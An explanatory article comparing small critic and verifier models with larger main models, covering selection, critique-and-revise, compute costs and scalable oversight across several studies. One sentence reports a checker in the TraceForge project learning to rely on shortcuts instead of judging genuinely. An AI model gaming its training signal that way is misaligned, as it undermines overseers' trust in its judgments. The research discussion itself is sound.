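# Small critic models versus larger main models: what a critic adds to output quality and oversight, and what it costs

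## What a critic model does, and what replacing scale would mean

A critic model is a language model that reads a task and another model's answer, then writes what is wrong with the answer. Developers use critics to improve AI systems' output and to help people check it. A critic can be much smaller than the model it reviews, so some researchers see it as a cheap alternative to building a larger model.

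OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) includes an example in which a critic model, CriticGPT, finds a bug in ChatGPT's code. The code is a Python function that should open the file at a given path but refuse any file outside the directory "/safedir". It turns the path into an absolute one and tests whether it starts with "/safedir". The path of a file in "/safedir_private" also starts that way, so the function would open that file too. CriticGPT flags the test and comments that users could get round it with similarly named directories or with symbolic links (entries that redirect to a file somewhere else). It recommends a Python function that compares two paths folder by folder.

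OpenAI's example ends with the comment, and CriticGPT is not a cheap model, since OpenAI built it from GPT-4. Suppose instead that a much cheaper model had written the same comment, and that ChatGPT then read it and rewrote the test. The large model would still do nearly all the writing, and the cheap one would supply two or three sentences. Copying the comment's recommendation would fix only one of the two problems it raises. Comparing paths folder by folder excludes "/safedir_private", but the code also has to resolve symbolic links beforehand.

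In this exchange ChatGPT is the generator, or main model, which produces the answer, code or text that someone wants to improve. The critic comments on that output. A verifier gives a score or verdict without written feedback. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a typical verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It reads a school maths problem and a proposed solution, then outputs the probability that the solution is correct.

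Researchers use "critic" and "verifier" loosely. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls both kinds "verifiers" and separates "discriminative" ones, which output a number, from "generative" ones, which write a critique or judgement. The "critic" in *TraceForge* (2026), a project on training a model to imitate real reasoning traces, outputs a probability and so functions as a verifier. The difference matters in practice because a number is enough to rank ten answers, but it doesn't identify what the generator should fix or where a human reviewer should look.

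### Four uses of a critic

A numerical score is enough to choose among samples. In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ, a verifier scores each one, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues built their verifier by briefly fine-tuning a generator on about 7,500 problems, sampling 100 solutions to each, labelling every solution by whether its final answer was right, and training another model to predict the label. These labels are crude because a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as correct. A critic can also select among samples if its comments end in a verdict.

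Selection cannot return an answer that the generator never wrote, so it cannot help when the generator has no chance of getting a question right. If the generator gets a question right with probability p, and the samples are independent, then at least one of N samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.2 and N = 10, that probability is 89%. This is the upper limit on accuracy, which a perfect verifier would reach and a real one falls below.

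Written feedback is most useful when the generator gets another try. In critique-and-revise, the generator answers, the critic comments, and the generator rewrites its answer with the comments as input. The revision can be an answer that the generator was unlikely to produce through plain sampling, however many samples it drew, but more steps have to succeed. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a critic trained for one particular generator and rewarded only if its comment identifies a real weakness, the generator acts on the comment, and the targeted aspect of the answer improves. The reward needs all three conditions because a sound comment may ask for a change that this generator cannot make, and a second draft may improve for reasons other than the comment.

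In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to revise its own work, then compared revision with selection on competition maths. Easier questions tended to gain more from revision, presumably because the first attempt was already on the right track. Harder ones could need fresh attempts using different approaches. GitHub added a critic called Rubber Duck to its Copilot command-line coding agent in April 2026. The agent can request a review after drafting a plan, after writing complex code, or between writing tests and running them. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic comments but does not edit the files itself.

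A critic can also supply a training signal for the generator. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* trains the generator to prefer revisions that succeeded, so that it learns to write the improved answer the first time. In *TraceForge*, the generator writes 5,000 reasoning traces per round, and each one that fails to pass for genuine becomes a training example for it. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes making critics the main source of feedback for training models that outperform human experts, with people supervising only a small share of cases. Unlike with selection and revision, the developer pays for the critic only during training, and the generator then runs alone.

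The remaining use of a critic is to help a person judge whether an answer is good, and the answer itself may never change. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, gave code reviewers a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which the reviewers could keep, edit, delete or add to. The reviewers' verdicts can then be used in training as human feedback, which is why OpenAI wanted the critic. An unreliable critic may still be worth having in this role because the person can reject a bad comment, though a plausible false one can also mislead them.

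### What a model costs to train and to run

Pre-training compute is the computation a developer uses once, for a model's main training run. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the model. Both grow with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (the word fragments the model reads and writes).

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the usual rule of thumb for estimating compute. Passing one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about 4N operations, so each training token takes about 6N in total. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses these factors of 2 and 6.

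The rule leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones. For a standard design, the ratio of that compute to the 2N term is the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the model's internal width. At a width of 8,192, the two are equal at about 98,000 tokens. The extra compute is negligible when a critic reads one function, but not when it reads a whole day's work by a coding agent.

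A 70-billion-parameter generator that answers a 500-token question in 1,000 tokens processes 1,500 tokens at 140 billion operations each, or about 2.1 × 10^14 operations in total. A 7-billion-parameter critic that reads those 1,500 tokens and writes 300 more uses a tenth as much computation per token, which adds 12%. To revise its answer, the generator then reads the 300 tokens of criticism and writes another 1,000 tokens, which adds 87% even if the system reuses its stored calculations. Together, the critique and revision roughly double the computation, and most of the increase comes from the revision.

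### Equivalent scale and matched budget

Claims that a critic "replaces scale" usually rest on equivalent scale, which is how much larger a model would have to be to match what the critic or verifier achieves. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) formalize this as the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The gain is C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model that uses the added technique and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without it would need to perform as well.

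Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier was more accurate than a 175-billion-parameter generator without one. They put the verifier's benefit at roughly a 30-fold increase in model size, and Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 26-fold. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but using it raised the compute per question 200-fold, because the system wrote a hundred solutions and scored each one. Those 200 passes through a 6-billion-parameter model take about seven times the compute of a single pass through the 175-billion-parameter one.

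"Thirty times" may refer to parameters or to training compute. The two ratios match for the GPT-3 models in this example only because OpenAI trained them all on the same number of tokens. If a developer increases the training data in proportion to the model's size, 30 times the compute trains a model only about five and a half times as large. The result also comes from a single benchmark. Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique with a gain of 5 on one test may be less useful overall than five times the training, because more pre-training tends to help with nearly everything, while a maths verifier helps with maths.

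A matched budget is the sterner test: both methods spend the same computation or money, and the better result wins. Snell and colleagues set up such a comparison between a small model with extra inference compute and a model about 14 times larger without it. Suppose that both models train on X tokens and then process Y tokens over their working lives. By the rule of thumb the small model costs 6NX + 2NY, and one M times larger costs M times that sum. To use up the same total, the small model can multiply its inference spending by

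k = M + 3(M − 1)X/Y

With M = 14 and equal numbers of training and inference tokens, k is 53. If inference tokens outnumber training tokens ten to one, k drops to about 18, and if training tokens outnumber inference tokens ten to one, it rises to 404. The comparison therefore depends on how heavily people will use the model, which benchmark tables rarely show. A lightly used model leaves plenty of room for checking and rewriting, but as use grows, k falls toward the size ratio, M.

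Even this comparison holds the training recipe fixed. The standard "Chinchilla" recipe for dividing pre-training compute between parameters and data does not account for inference compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who knows the inference budget in advance should depart substantially from the recipe by training a smaller model on more data. A fair comparison for the critic may therefore require a generator that nobody has built yet.

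### Three meanings of "small"

A small critic might have fewer parameters than the generator, process fewer tokens, or have had less training. People cite results of each kind for "small critics", but many involve critics that are small in only one of these ways.

Cobbe and colleagues normally gave the verifier as many parameters as the generator. When they varied the sizes separately, a verifier much smaller than its generator still helped a good deal, and they suspected that it was relying on fairly coarse cues. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reports that specially trained critics with 7 billion parameters outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model without that training. Because this compares two critics, it does not by itself show that a critic can be smaller than the generator it corrects. *TraceForge*'s developers began with a checker smaller than the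 generator, found that it had learned to rely on shortcuts within a few hundred training steps, and ended up making it at least as large as the generator.

GitHub's Rubber Duck is hard to describe as a small model checking a big one. In GitHub's own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap to Claude Opus 4.6, the stronger model in Sonnet's family. GitHub does not claim that GPT-5.4 is a lesser model than Sonnet. It stresses that the reviewer comes from a different family, with different blind spots, and that the agent calls on it sparingly. A month later, GitHub (2026) extended the tool so that a Claude model could also review GPT's work.

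CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint as the ChatGPT models in the study and is smaller only in that it received less fine-tuning. Matching it at catching planted bugs is estimated to take about 30 times the pre-training compute. It would therefore replace a larger critic, and the estimate doesn't directly show how large a generator would have to be to write better code.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) shows a related result, in which a 3-billion-parameter model with extra inference compute beats a model 135 times its size on two maths benchmarks. The small model is the generator, and no small critic is involved.

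### A better answer or a better-informed judge

Much of the interest in critics comes from research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI output they could not judge well, or could not afford to judge, unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. In its experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable model did better than the model alone and better than they had done by themselves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, which need not involve a person. A cheap critic correcting an expensive generator fits that definition whether or not it helps anyone judge the output.

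Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of making sure that a system is aligned, relative to building one that is not, including developer time, additional compute and lost performance. A critic used for oversight adds to this tax if it slows a product down without improving it. If it also improves the product, the tax shrinks, and a company might buy the critic even if it doesn't care about oversight.

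Advocates of using a critic instead of scaling up argue that spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding it, so a small model can improve a large one's output for much less than another round of pre-training would cost. Their best evidence comes from tests in which a modestly sized generator with a checker outperformed a much larger generator without one.

People who favour spending the money on the main model argue that a critic can fix only the mistakes it recognises, while a stronger main model makes fewer mistakes across many kinds of task. They suspect that much of the critic's measured benefit comes from the extra inference compute, which the main model could have used without a critic.

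People who value critics as an aid to oversight care about what a person learns from the critique. They would consider a critic worthwhile even if it changed none of the answers, provided that reviewers stopped approving bad ones.

A critic's comments can be used to improve an answer or to inform the person judging it. If ChatGPT uses the comment about "/safedir" to fix its code, the user gets a safer function but isn't told about the original flaw. If the comment goes to a reviewer instead, the code is still broken, but the reviewer knows about the problem.

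## The case that a small critic can stand in for scale

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this makes it fragile on long problems, because a solution that goes wrong early soon becomes unrecoverable and the model has no mechanism for correcting itself. If a maths problem takes eight steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the whole problem only 43% of the time. A checker reads the finished solution and needs to detect only one bad step to reject a wrong one. It also has to accept correct solutions, but Cobbe and colleagues still regard checking as simpler in general than generating, and the case for small critics starts from that belief.

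A critic can also specialise. A general-purpose generator has to be good at whatever its users ask for, but a developer can train a critic for one job, such as finding bugs in competition code, without changing the generator. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) gives practical reasons for leaving the generator frozen. Many users can reach a large model only through its owner's interface and cannot train it. Those who can train it have to store another copy of a huge model for each task, and the training may disturb its general abilities. A critic hundreds of times smaller takes little compute to train and works with a model that is already in use.

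### Choosing among a small model's answers

The best-known early evidence comes from school maths. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them, but OpenAI's GPT-3 models often failed. To see how much a bigger model would help, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 at several sizes. By their own "naive" extrapolation from the results, a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had.

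Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers on solutions sampled from a generator and labelled by whether their final answers were correct. They stopped training the generator after two passes through the problems. Longer training kept improving its accuracy when it gave a single answer, but its samples became more alike, so it was less likely to produce at least one correct solution in a hundred tries. The verifier started as a copy of this generator and learned to predict, after every token, whether the solution would turn out right. A version that gave one score at the end learned faster at first but soon overfitted. They suspect that scoring every token helped the verifier follow the reasoning instead of memorising the answers.

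The 6-billion-parameter generator alone solved 20.6% of the problems. *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports that letting the verifier choose among a hundred solutions added about 20 percentage points. This lifted the small generator slightly above the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter one, which is the basis for the "30x" claim.

With enough training data, a verifier also helped the 175-billion-parameter generator, and it needed fewer training problems to do so than with the smaller generator. With a small training set, the verifier didn't help a generator of either size, apparently because it memorised correct answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning.

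Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Advocates of small critics can cite this result in favor of putting most of the parameters into the generator and using little compute to check its work.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite with much smaller models. They had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million problems in the style of GSM8K, with short Python programs as solutions, for about $3,600. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on this material raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 44.6% to 68.2%. Adding a verifier of the same size to choose among 48 solutions raised it to 81.5%. Together, the two small models outscored GPT-3.5 itself (77.4%) and roughly matched two fine-tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 (81.6% and 82.3%). The verifier made up for only part of the difference in scale, since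 23.6 of the 36.9 points gained came from the new training data.

The table gives the accuracy of each pairing on GSM8K.

| Generator size | No verifier | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 63.1% | 68.9% | 67.3% | 76.1% |
| 350M | 65.9% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| 1.3B | 68.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 81.5% |

With the largest generator, a verifier about a quarter of its size delivered three-quarters of the full gain, and a verifier a tenth of its size delivered only a quarter of it. A tiny generator with a large verifier (76.1%) beat a large generator with a tiny verifier (71.7%). Liu and colleagues remark that this goes against the intuition that checking is easier than generating. The result may be partly because their generators had all learned from the same synthetic problems and differed by only five points to begin with, which left little to gain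 from a bigger one. Still, the two studies' results conflict on how a developer should divide a fixed number of parameters between the two models.

Liu and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter verifier on solutions from a generator of the same size, then used it on the 1.3-billion-parameter generator. Accuracy reached 78.1%, almost the same as with a 350-million-parameter verifier trained for the larger generator. This result also favours a separate checker, because a developer who replaces the generator may be able to keep the old verifier for a while.

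### Training a critic to write useful comments

Akyürek and colleagues wanted a small critic whose comments would help a large model revise its work. Their critic was T5-large, with 770 million parameters, and the generator was GPT-3, which is more than 200 times larger. Comments are hard to score directly because quite different ones may lead to the same correct answer, so the researchers scored the revision instead.

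The critic first learned to imitate example critiques, using human-written ones where available. It then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. The critic comments on one of GPT-3's answers, GPT-3 revises the answer, and a program rewards the critic based on how close the revision is to a reference answer. The critic gradually learns to write comments that lead to better revisions, while GPT-3 stays the same.

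One test was to alphabetize lists of up to twelve words. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists perfectly on its own, but only 38.9% with comments from a critic trained only by imitation. That critic had learned from example critiques of lists the researchers scrambled themselves, and GPT-3's real mistakes were different. Training the critic further with reinforcement learning raised the figure to 66.1%. The 27-point recovery is a good argument for training a critic on the mistakes its generator actually makes.

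The result is a weaker argument for having a critic at all. When Akyürek and colleagues told GPT-3 to improve its answer without giving it a critique, it got 65.9% of the lists right, about two fewer in a test of 1,000 than with critiques from the small model, T5-large. With reference critiques, it got 75.9% right. GPT-3 could evidently use good criticism, but T5-large gave it little.

The critic did relatively better at correcting plans for household tasks, such as putting soap in a dishwasher. The revised plans scored 22.1 for word overlap with reference plans, compared with 15.8 when revised without a critic and 40.7 with human critiques, but the test had only 169 examples. The corresponding scores for summaries were 55.1, 54.3 and 58.3.

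Programming offers a better reward than word overlap, because unit tests can run the revised code and check its output. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used such tests to train a critic with a method called CTRL. They describe a round of critique and revision by two probabilities: p_cc is the chance that correct code stays correct, and p_cw is the chance that wrong code becomes correct. If a share a of the solutions is correct before the round, the share afterwards is

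a′ = a · p_cc + (1 − a) · p_cw

In a simulation, a strong critic has p_cc = 0.9 (the chance that a correct solution stays correct after a round) and p_cw = 0.3 (the chance that a wrong one becomes correct). Starting from 10% correct, one round would give 36%, and repeated rounds would approach 75%. For a weak critic with p_cc = 0.7 and p_cw = 0.15, one round would give 20.5%, and the limit would be 33%. The limit is p_cw / (1 − p_cc + p_cw), where each round breaks as many solutions as it fixes. A critic that finds too much fault with good code therefore keeps the limit low, however many rounds the system runs.

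The critic in the experiments starts as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model with 32 billion parameters. The generator during training is the same model with its weights frozen. Training has two stages:

1. The generator attempts a problem, and the unit tests show how it did. A template turns the result into a hint. For a partly working program, the hint gives an input on which it fails, along with the expected and actual outputs. For a program that fails everything, the hint suggests starting afresh. The model writes a critique with the hint in view, and the developers then train it to produce the same critique without the hint.
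2. The critic writes eight critiques of the same attempt, and the generator produces a revision from each. A revision earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the unit tests and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the critiques that led to working code more likely and the others less likely.

Each adjustment is proportional to A = (R − μ)/σ, which measures how a critique did relative to its group. R is the critique's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's eight rewards. If two of the eight revisions work, the successful critiques get about +1.73 each and the other six get about −0.58 each. If all eight work, or none does, every critique gets zero. The training therefore concentrates on attempts where the content of the critique makes a difference.

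Once trained, the critic has no access to the unit tests. It reads the problem and the code, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. Revision continues until the verdict is "correct" or the system reaches the round limit.

On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the generator alone solved 7.88%. After the first stage of training, the critic was better at telling working code from broken code, but a round of revision raised the pass rate only to 8.36%, because it fixed 3.52% of the solutions and broke 3.03%. After the second stage, a round fixed 4.73% and broke 0.85%, for a pass rate of 11.76%. Five rounds raised the pass rate to 16.24%. This gain of 8.4 percentage points is the "106.1% relative" improvement in the abstract. The system still failed on about five problems out of six.

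Gains on easier tests were smaller. Over five rounds, the score on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, rose from 30.54% to 33.39%, and the score on the basic exercises in MBPP+ rose from 77.83% to 78.68%. The critic raised the average over the three benchmarks from 38.75% to 42.77%, closing most of the gap with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger generator that averaged 43.53% on its own. GPT-4o remained ahead on CodeContests, with 20.61%.

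Xie and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the same critic, without retraining it for the new generator. These are GPT-4o's pass rates after five rounds with different critics:

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.61% | 35.18% | 76.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 19.52% | 35.54% | 76.08% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained with CTRL | 25.45% | 34.11% | 77.94% |

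GPT-4o's score on the competition problems did not improve when it criticised its own solutions, but it rose by nearly five points when a weaker model trained as a critic commented on them. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that a weaker critic can guide a stronger generator. The LiveCodeBench results complicate the claim, because the trained critic did worse on that benchmark than the same model before training. Even so, the trained critic was the only one that improved GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

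CTRL provides little evidence about how small a critic can be. Before training anything, Xie and colleagues tried critics of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and gave them the test results. The 7-billion-parameter critic never helped, and it cut the pass rate of a generator its own size by a third. The 14-billion-parameter critic raised the 32-billion-parameter generator's pass rate by 30% in relative terms, and the largest critic raised it by 50%. They chose the largest for training, so the experiment doesn't show how well CTRL would work on a small critic.

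*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* trains smaller critics on conversation, summarisation, question answering, maths and code. Its method, RCO, uses a 72-billion-parameter model as a judge because unit tests cannot score a conversation. The critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the generator writes five revisions for each critique. The judge compares each revision with the original answer twice, swapping the order to offset any bias towards whichever comes first. A critique's reward is the share of its ten comparisons that the revisions win, with a tie counting as half a win.

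In the final test, GPT-4 preferred the revision 81.1% of the time when the comments came from a trained LLaMA-2 critic with 7 billion parameters, compared with 70.8% for the same critic before training and 72.4% for an untrained LLaMA-2 critic with 70 billion. Training therefore raised the rate by about ten points, compared with less than two for a tenfold increase in parameters. The rate was 72.6% when the generators revised without any critique, so the untrained 70-billion-parameter critic added nothing. This is the clearest support in these studies for the idea that criticism is a narrow skill that a small model can learn.

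The answers under review came from five generators with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The trained critics' advantage over revision without a critic was especially large for LLaMA-3-70B, the strongest of the five. A small critic could therefore help a much larger generator, at least with GPT-4 as the judge.

Results on problems with known answers are less favourable to small critics. The generators' first attempts solved 42.05% of GSM8K. Comments from the trained 7-billion-parameter critic raised this to 64.31%, above the 52.50% achieved with the untrained LLaMA-2-70B. But the newer LLaMA-3-70B reached 76.14% as a critic with no special training, while the best small critic, a trained LLaMA-3-8B, reached 70.97%. In GPT-4's preferences, the small critic had beaten LLaMA-3-70B by 84.3% to 82.2%. A large critic that can solve the problem itself may be passing the solution on in its comments, and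 training a small model to criticise doesn't give it the ability to solve the problem.

### Combining weak verifiers

A developer might also use verifiers that others have already released. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combine 33 of them, each with 7 to 72 billion parameters, in a system called Weaver. Some are reward models, which output a score, and others are ordinary language models prompted to act as judges. The generator, Llama 3.3 70B, writes a hundred answers to each question. The questions come from four benchmarks covering maths, graduate-level science and general academic knowledge.

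A simple average of the scores from ten highly ranked reward models picked a right answer 69.1% of the time, barely better than the generator's first answer, which was right 68.4% of the time. Some verifiers are much more accurate than others, so the system needs an estimate of each one's accuracy. It could learn this from thousands of labelled answers, but Weaver infers most of it from how often the verifiers agree.

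Weaver first turns every score into approval or rejection and discards the least useful verifiers. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, which the researchers estimate from labels on about 1% of the questions. Let a₁ be the chance that verifier 1 approves a correct answer and b₁ the chance that it approves a wrong one, and likewise for verifier 2. If the two make their mistakes independently, then

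P(both approve) = π · a₁ · a₂ + (1 − π) · b₁ · b₂

The program can count how often two verifiers both approve an answer without knowing which answers are correct. An equation relates that count to the reliability of the two verifiers, and the program uses the equations for all pairs to estimate each verifier's reliability. A verifier's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a/b, where a is the share of correct answers it approves and b is the share of wrong answers it approves. A verifier that approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones doubles the odds, and one that approves 90% and 30% triples them. If the odds start even and both verifiers approve, the odds become six to one, which is a probability of 86%.

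With these weights the system chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for taking the most common answer among the hundred. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained specifically for reasoning, scored 86.7% with a single answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues thus slightly outperformed a reasoning model on these benchmarks using a cheaper generator, which they did not train.

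The verifiers in that comparison were not small, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran another using only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.2% with majority voting and 70.0% with Weaver. The Weaver score is slightly better than that of a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter generator and slightly worse than that of a majority vote among a hundred of its answers.

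They also trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to reproduce the combined scores of Weaver's 33 verifiers, and it kept about 98% of the full system's accuracy. The paper gives the reduction in computation as 99.97% in some places and 97.3% in another, apparently because the lower figure also counts the computation used to write the hundred answers. The small verifier is 175 times smaller than the generator whose answers it ranks. It is specialized to a given task, because the researchers trained it on 80% of that task's questions and tested it on the rest. Training it also requires running the much larger verifiers first, because it learns from their scores.

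The assumption that verifiers err independently is only roughly true. As the researchers added more verifiers, accuracy improved by less each time because verifiers tend to share biases on hard questions, so a developer can't expect to approach a perfect verifier just by adding more weak ones.

### A very small model as a source of training feedback

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested an even smaller checker, OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters. It picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the larger model learns from those choices. It doesn't write critiques and has no role once the larger model is in use.

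The data came from a collection of conversations in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Tao and Li trained the small model on part of it, hid the human labels on the remainder, and had the small model label the remainder instead. It scores a response y to a prompt x by

r(x, y) = β log [π_w(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π_w is the probability that the small model would write the response after training on people's preferences, π_SFT is the probability before that training, and β is a constant. A response scores well if that training made the small model more likely to write it.

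The researchers then trained models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on these labels, trained others on the human labels for the same conversations, and rated the results with a separate large reward model. At 1.3 billion parameters, models trained on the small model's labels scored 4.84, compared with 4.63 for human labels and 4.52 for GPT-4's. At 13 billion, the scores were 6.91 with the small model's labels and 6.69 with human ones. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, it preferred those from models trained on the small model's labels about as often as those from models trained on human labels, which suggests that the two sets of labels were equally good.

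Making the labelling model larger hardly changed the score, which was 4.78 with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 4.91 with an 8-billion-parameter one. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because it worked from written instructions, while the other three had trained on the human labels. The human labels were also noisy. When the small model disagreed with the crowd workers, the response it chose was better nearly half the time.

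These findings are evidence that a small specialist can judge as well as a large generalist, but much weaker evidence that it can replace scale in the model it trains. Switching from human labels to the small model's labels raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by about 0.2, while moving to a 13-billion-parameter model raised the score by about 2.

### Checkable answers and specialised critics

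The main results look like this side by side. The last row gives scores from a reward model, not percentages.

| Study | Critic or verifier | Generator | Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | 6B verifier | 6B | School maths | Fine-tuned 175B generator | Slightly better |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.3B verifier | 1.3B | School maths | 68.2% | 81.5% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 0.77B critic | 175B | Sorting words | 65.9%, revising without a critic | 66.1% |
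| Xie and colleagues | 32B critic | 32B | Competition code | 7.88% | 16.24% |
| Xie and colleagues | 32B critic | GPT-4o, size unpublished | Competition code | 20.61% | 25.45% |
| *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* | 7B critic | 7B to 70B | Five kinds of task | 72.4% of revisions preferred, with an untrained 70B critic | 81.1% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 33 verifiers, up to 72B | 70B | Maths, science and general knowledge | 68.4% | 87.7% |
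| Tao and Li | 125M verifier | 1.3B | Conversation | 4.63, with human labels | 4.84 |

Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, such as the final number in a maths problem, the order of a list, or whether code passes its tests. This makes training a critic unusually cheap, because a developer can generate as many attempts as the budget allows and label them all automatically, as Cobbe and colleagues did.

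For conversation and summaries, the researchers had to rely on word overlap with a reference or on another model's preferences, so the best evidence of real gains on those tasks comes from human reviewers. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* includes a test in which reviewers compared revisions of 200 answers across its five tasks. They preferred revisions based on the trained 8-billion-parameter critic's comments 43% of the time and those based on the untrained LLaMA-3-70B's comments 23.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. The trained critic led by 25 percentage points for summaries and 12.5 for conversation.

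Nearly all the successful critics were also trained on the kind of task they were tested on. Weaver's 33 verifiers are the main exception, but their compressed version had to learn each task separately. Xie and colleagues tested their coding critic on pairs of answers about general knowledge, reasoning and maths as well as code. It picked the better answer 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

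## The case for spending the money on the main model

Some developers would rather improve the main model than train a critic. They argue that a stronger model also writes better criticism, that it can be trained to do the critic's job, and that the improvement helps with every task. A critic trained on competition code, by contrast, is of little use to a company whose customers mostly want letters and summaries.

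### Larger models write better criticism

Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI studied how criticism changes with model size. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

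The researchers asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Reviewers who also saw eight critiques from the best model found about 50% more flaws. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers without critiques, and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6.

Those extra flaws might have been spurious complaints that reviewers accepted too readily. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. The result is a proof of concept, because the models were far weaker than today's and people needed only about ten minutes for the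 task.

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing ability. A stronger model's summaries have fewer obvious flaws, so they are harder for it to criticise. Reviewers found nothing to criticise in less than 15% of the weakest model's summaries, but in more than 30% of the best model's. The stronger models' critiques of their own summaries were still helpful more often. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing.

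Only the larger models could use critiques to improve their answers, and small models gained little or nothing from revising. The large models did better with critiques than with plain revision only when they wrote several critiques and kept the one they scored as most helpful. Writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best one seemed to work even better.

The study also introduced a way to compare three abilities of the same model on one scale:

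- G, generation, is the average quality of a single answer.
- D, discrimination, is the quality of the better-scoring answer when the model writes two answers and gives each a score for whether it contains flaws.
- C, critique, is the quality of the answer that comes off better when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and a person judges how serious each valid criticism is.

The generator-discriminator-critique gaps are D − G, C − G and D − C, where each letter stands for a quality score. Quality can be a rating or a win rate. For the win rate, reviewers compare the chosen answer with one drawn at random from the same pair. Even a perfect chooser has a win rate of 75%, because half of the draws return the chosen answer, which counts as half a win.

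D − G and C − G were positive unless a model couldn't do the task at all, so both scores and critiques helped to pick better answers. For summaries, D − C was also positive and changed little as the models improved. The models could apparently detect some flaws that they did not put into words, although Saunders and colleagues warn that a score can also rest on irrelevant cues, such as the style of a careless writer. D − C was positive for logic puzzles too, but negative for addition and reading comprehension, where critiques were more useful than scores for picking good answers.

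A buyer who wants a critic to explain mistakes can't count on a larger model to close that gap. Saunders and colleagues also say they have no strong reason to think it is a fundamental trend that critiques improve with scale. They trained their critics only by imitation, and later training methods have made smaller critics more competitive.

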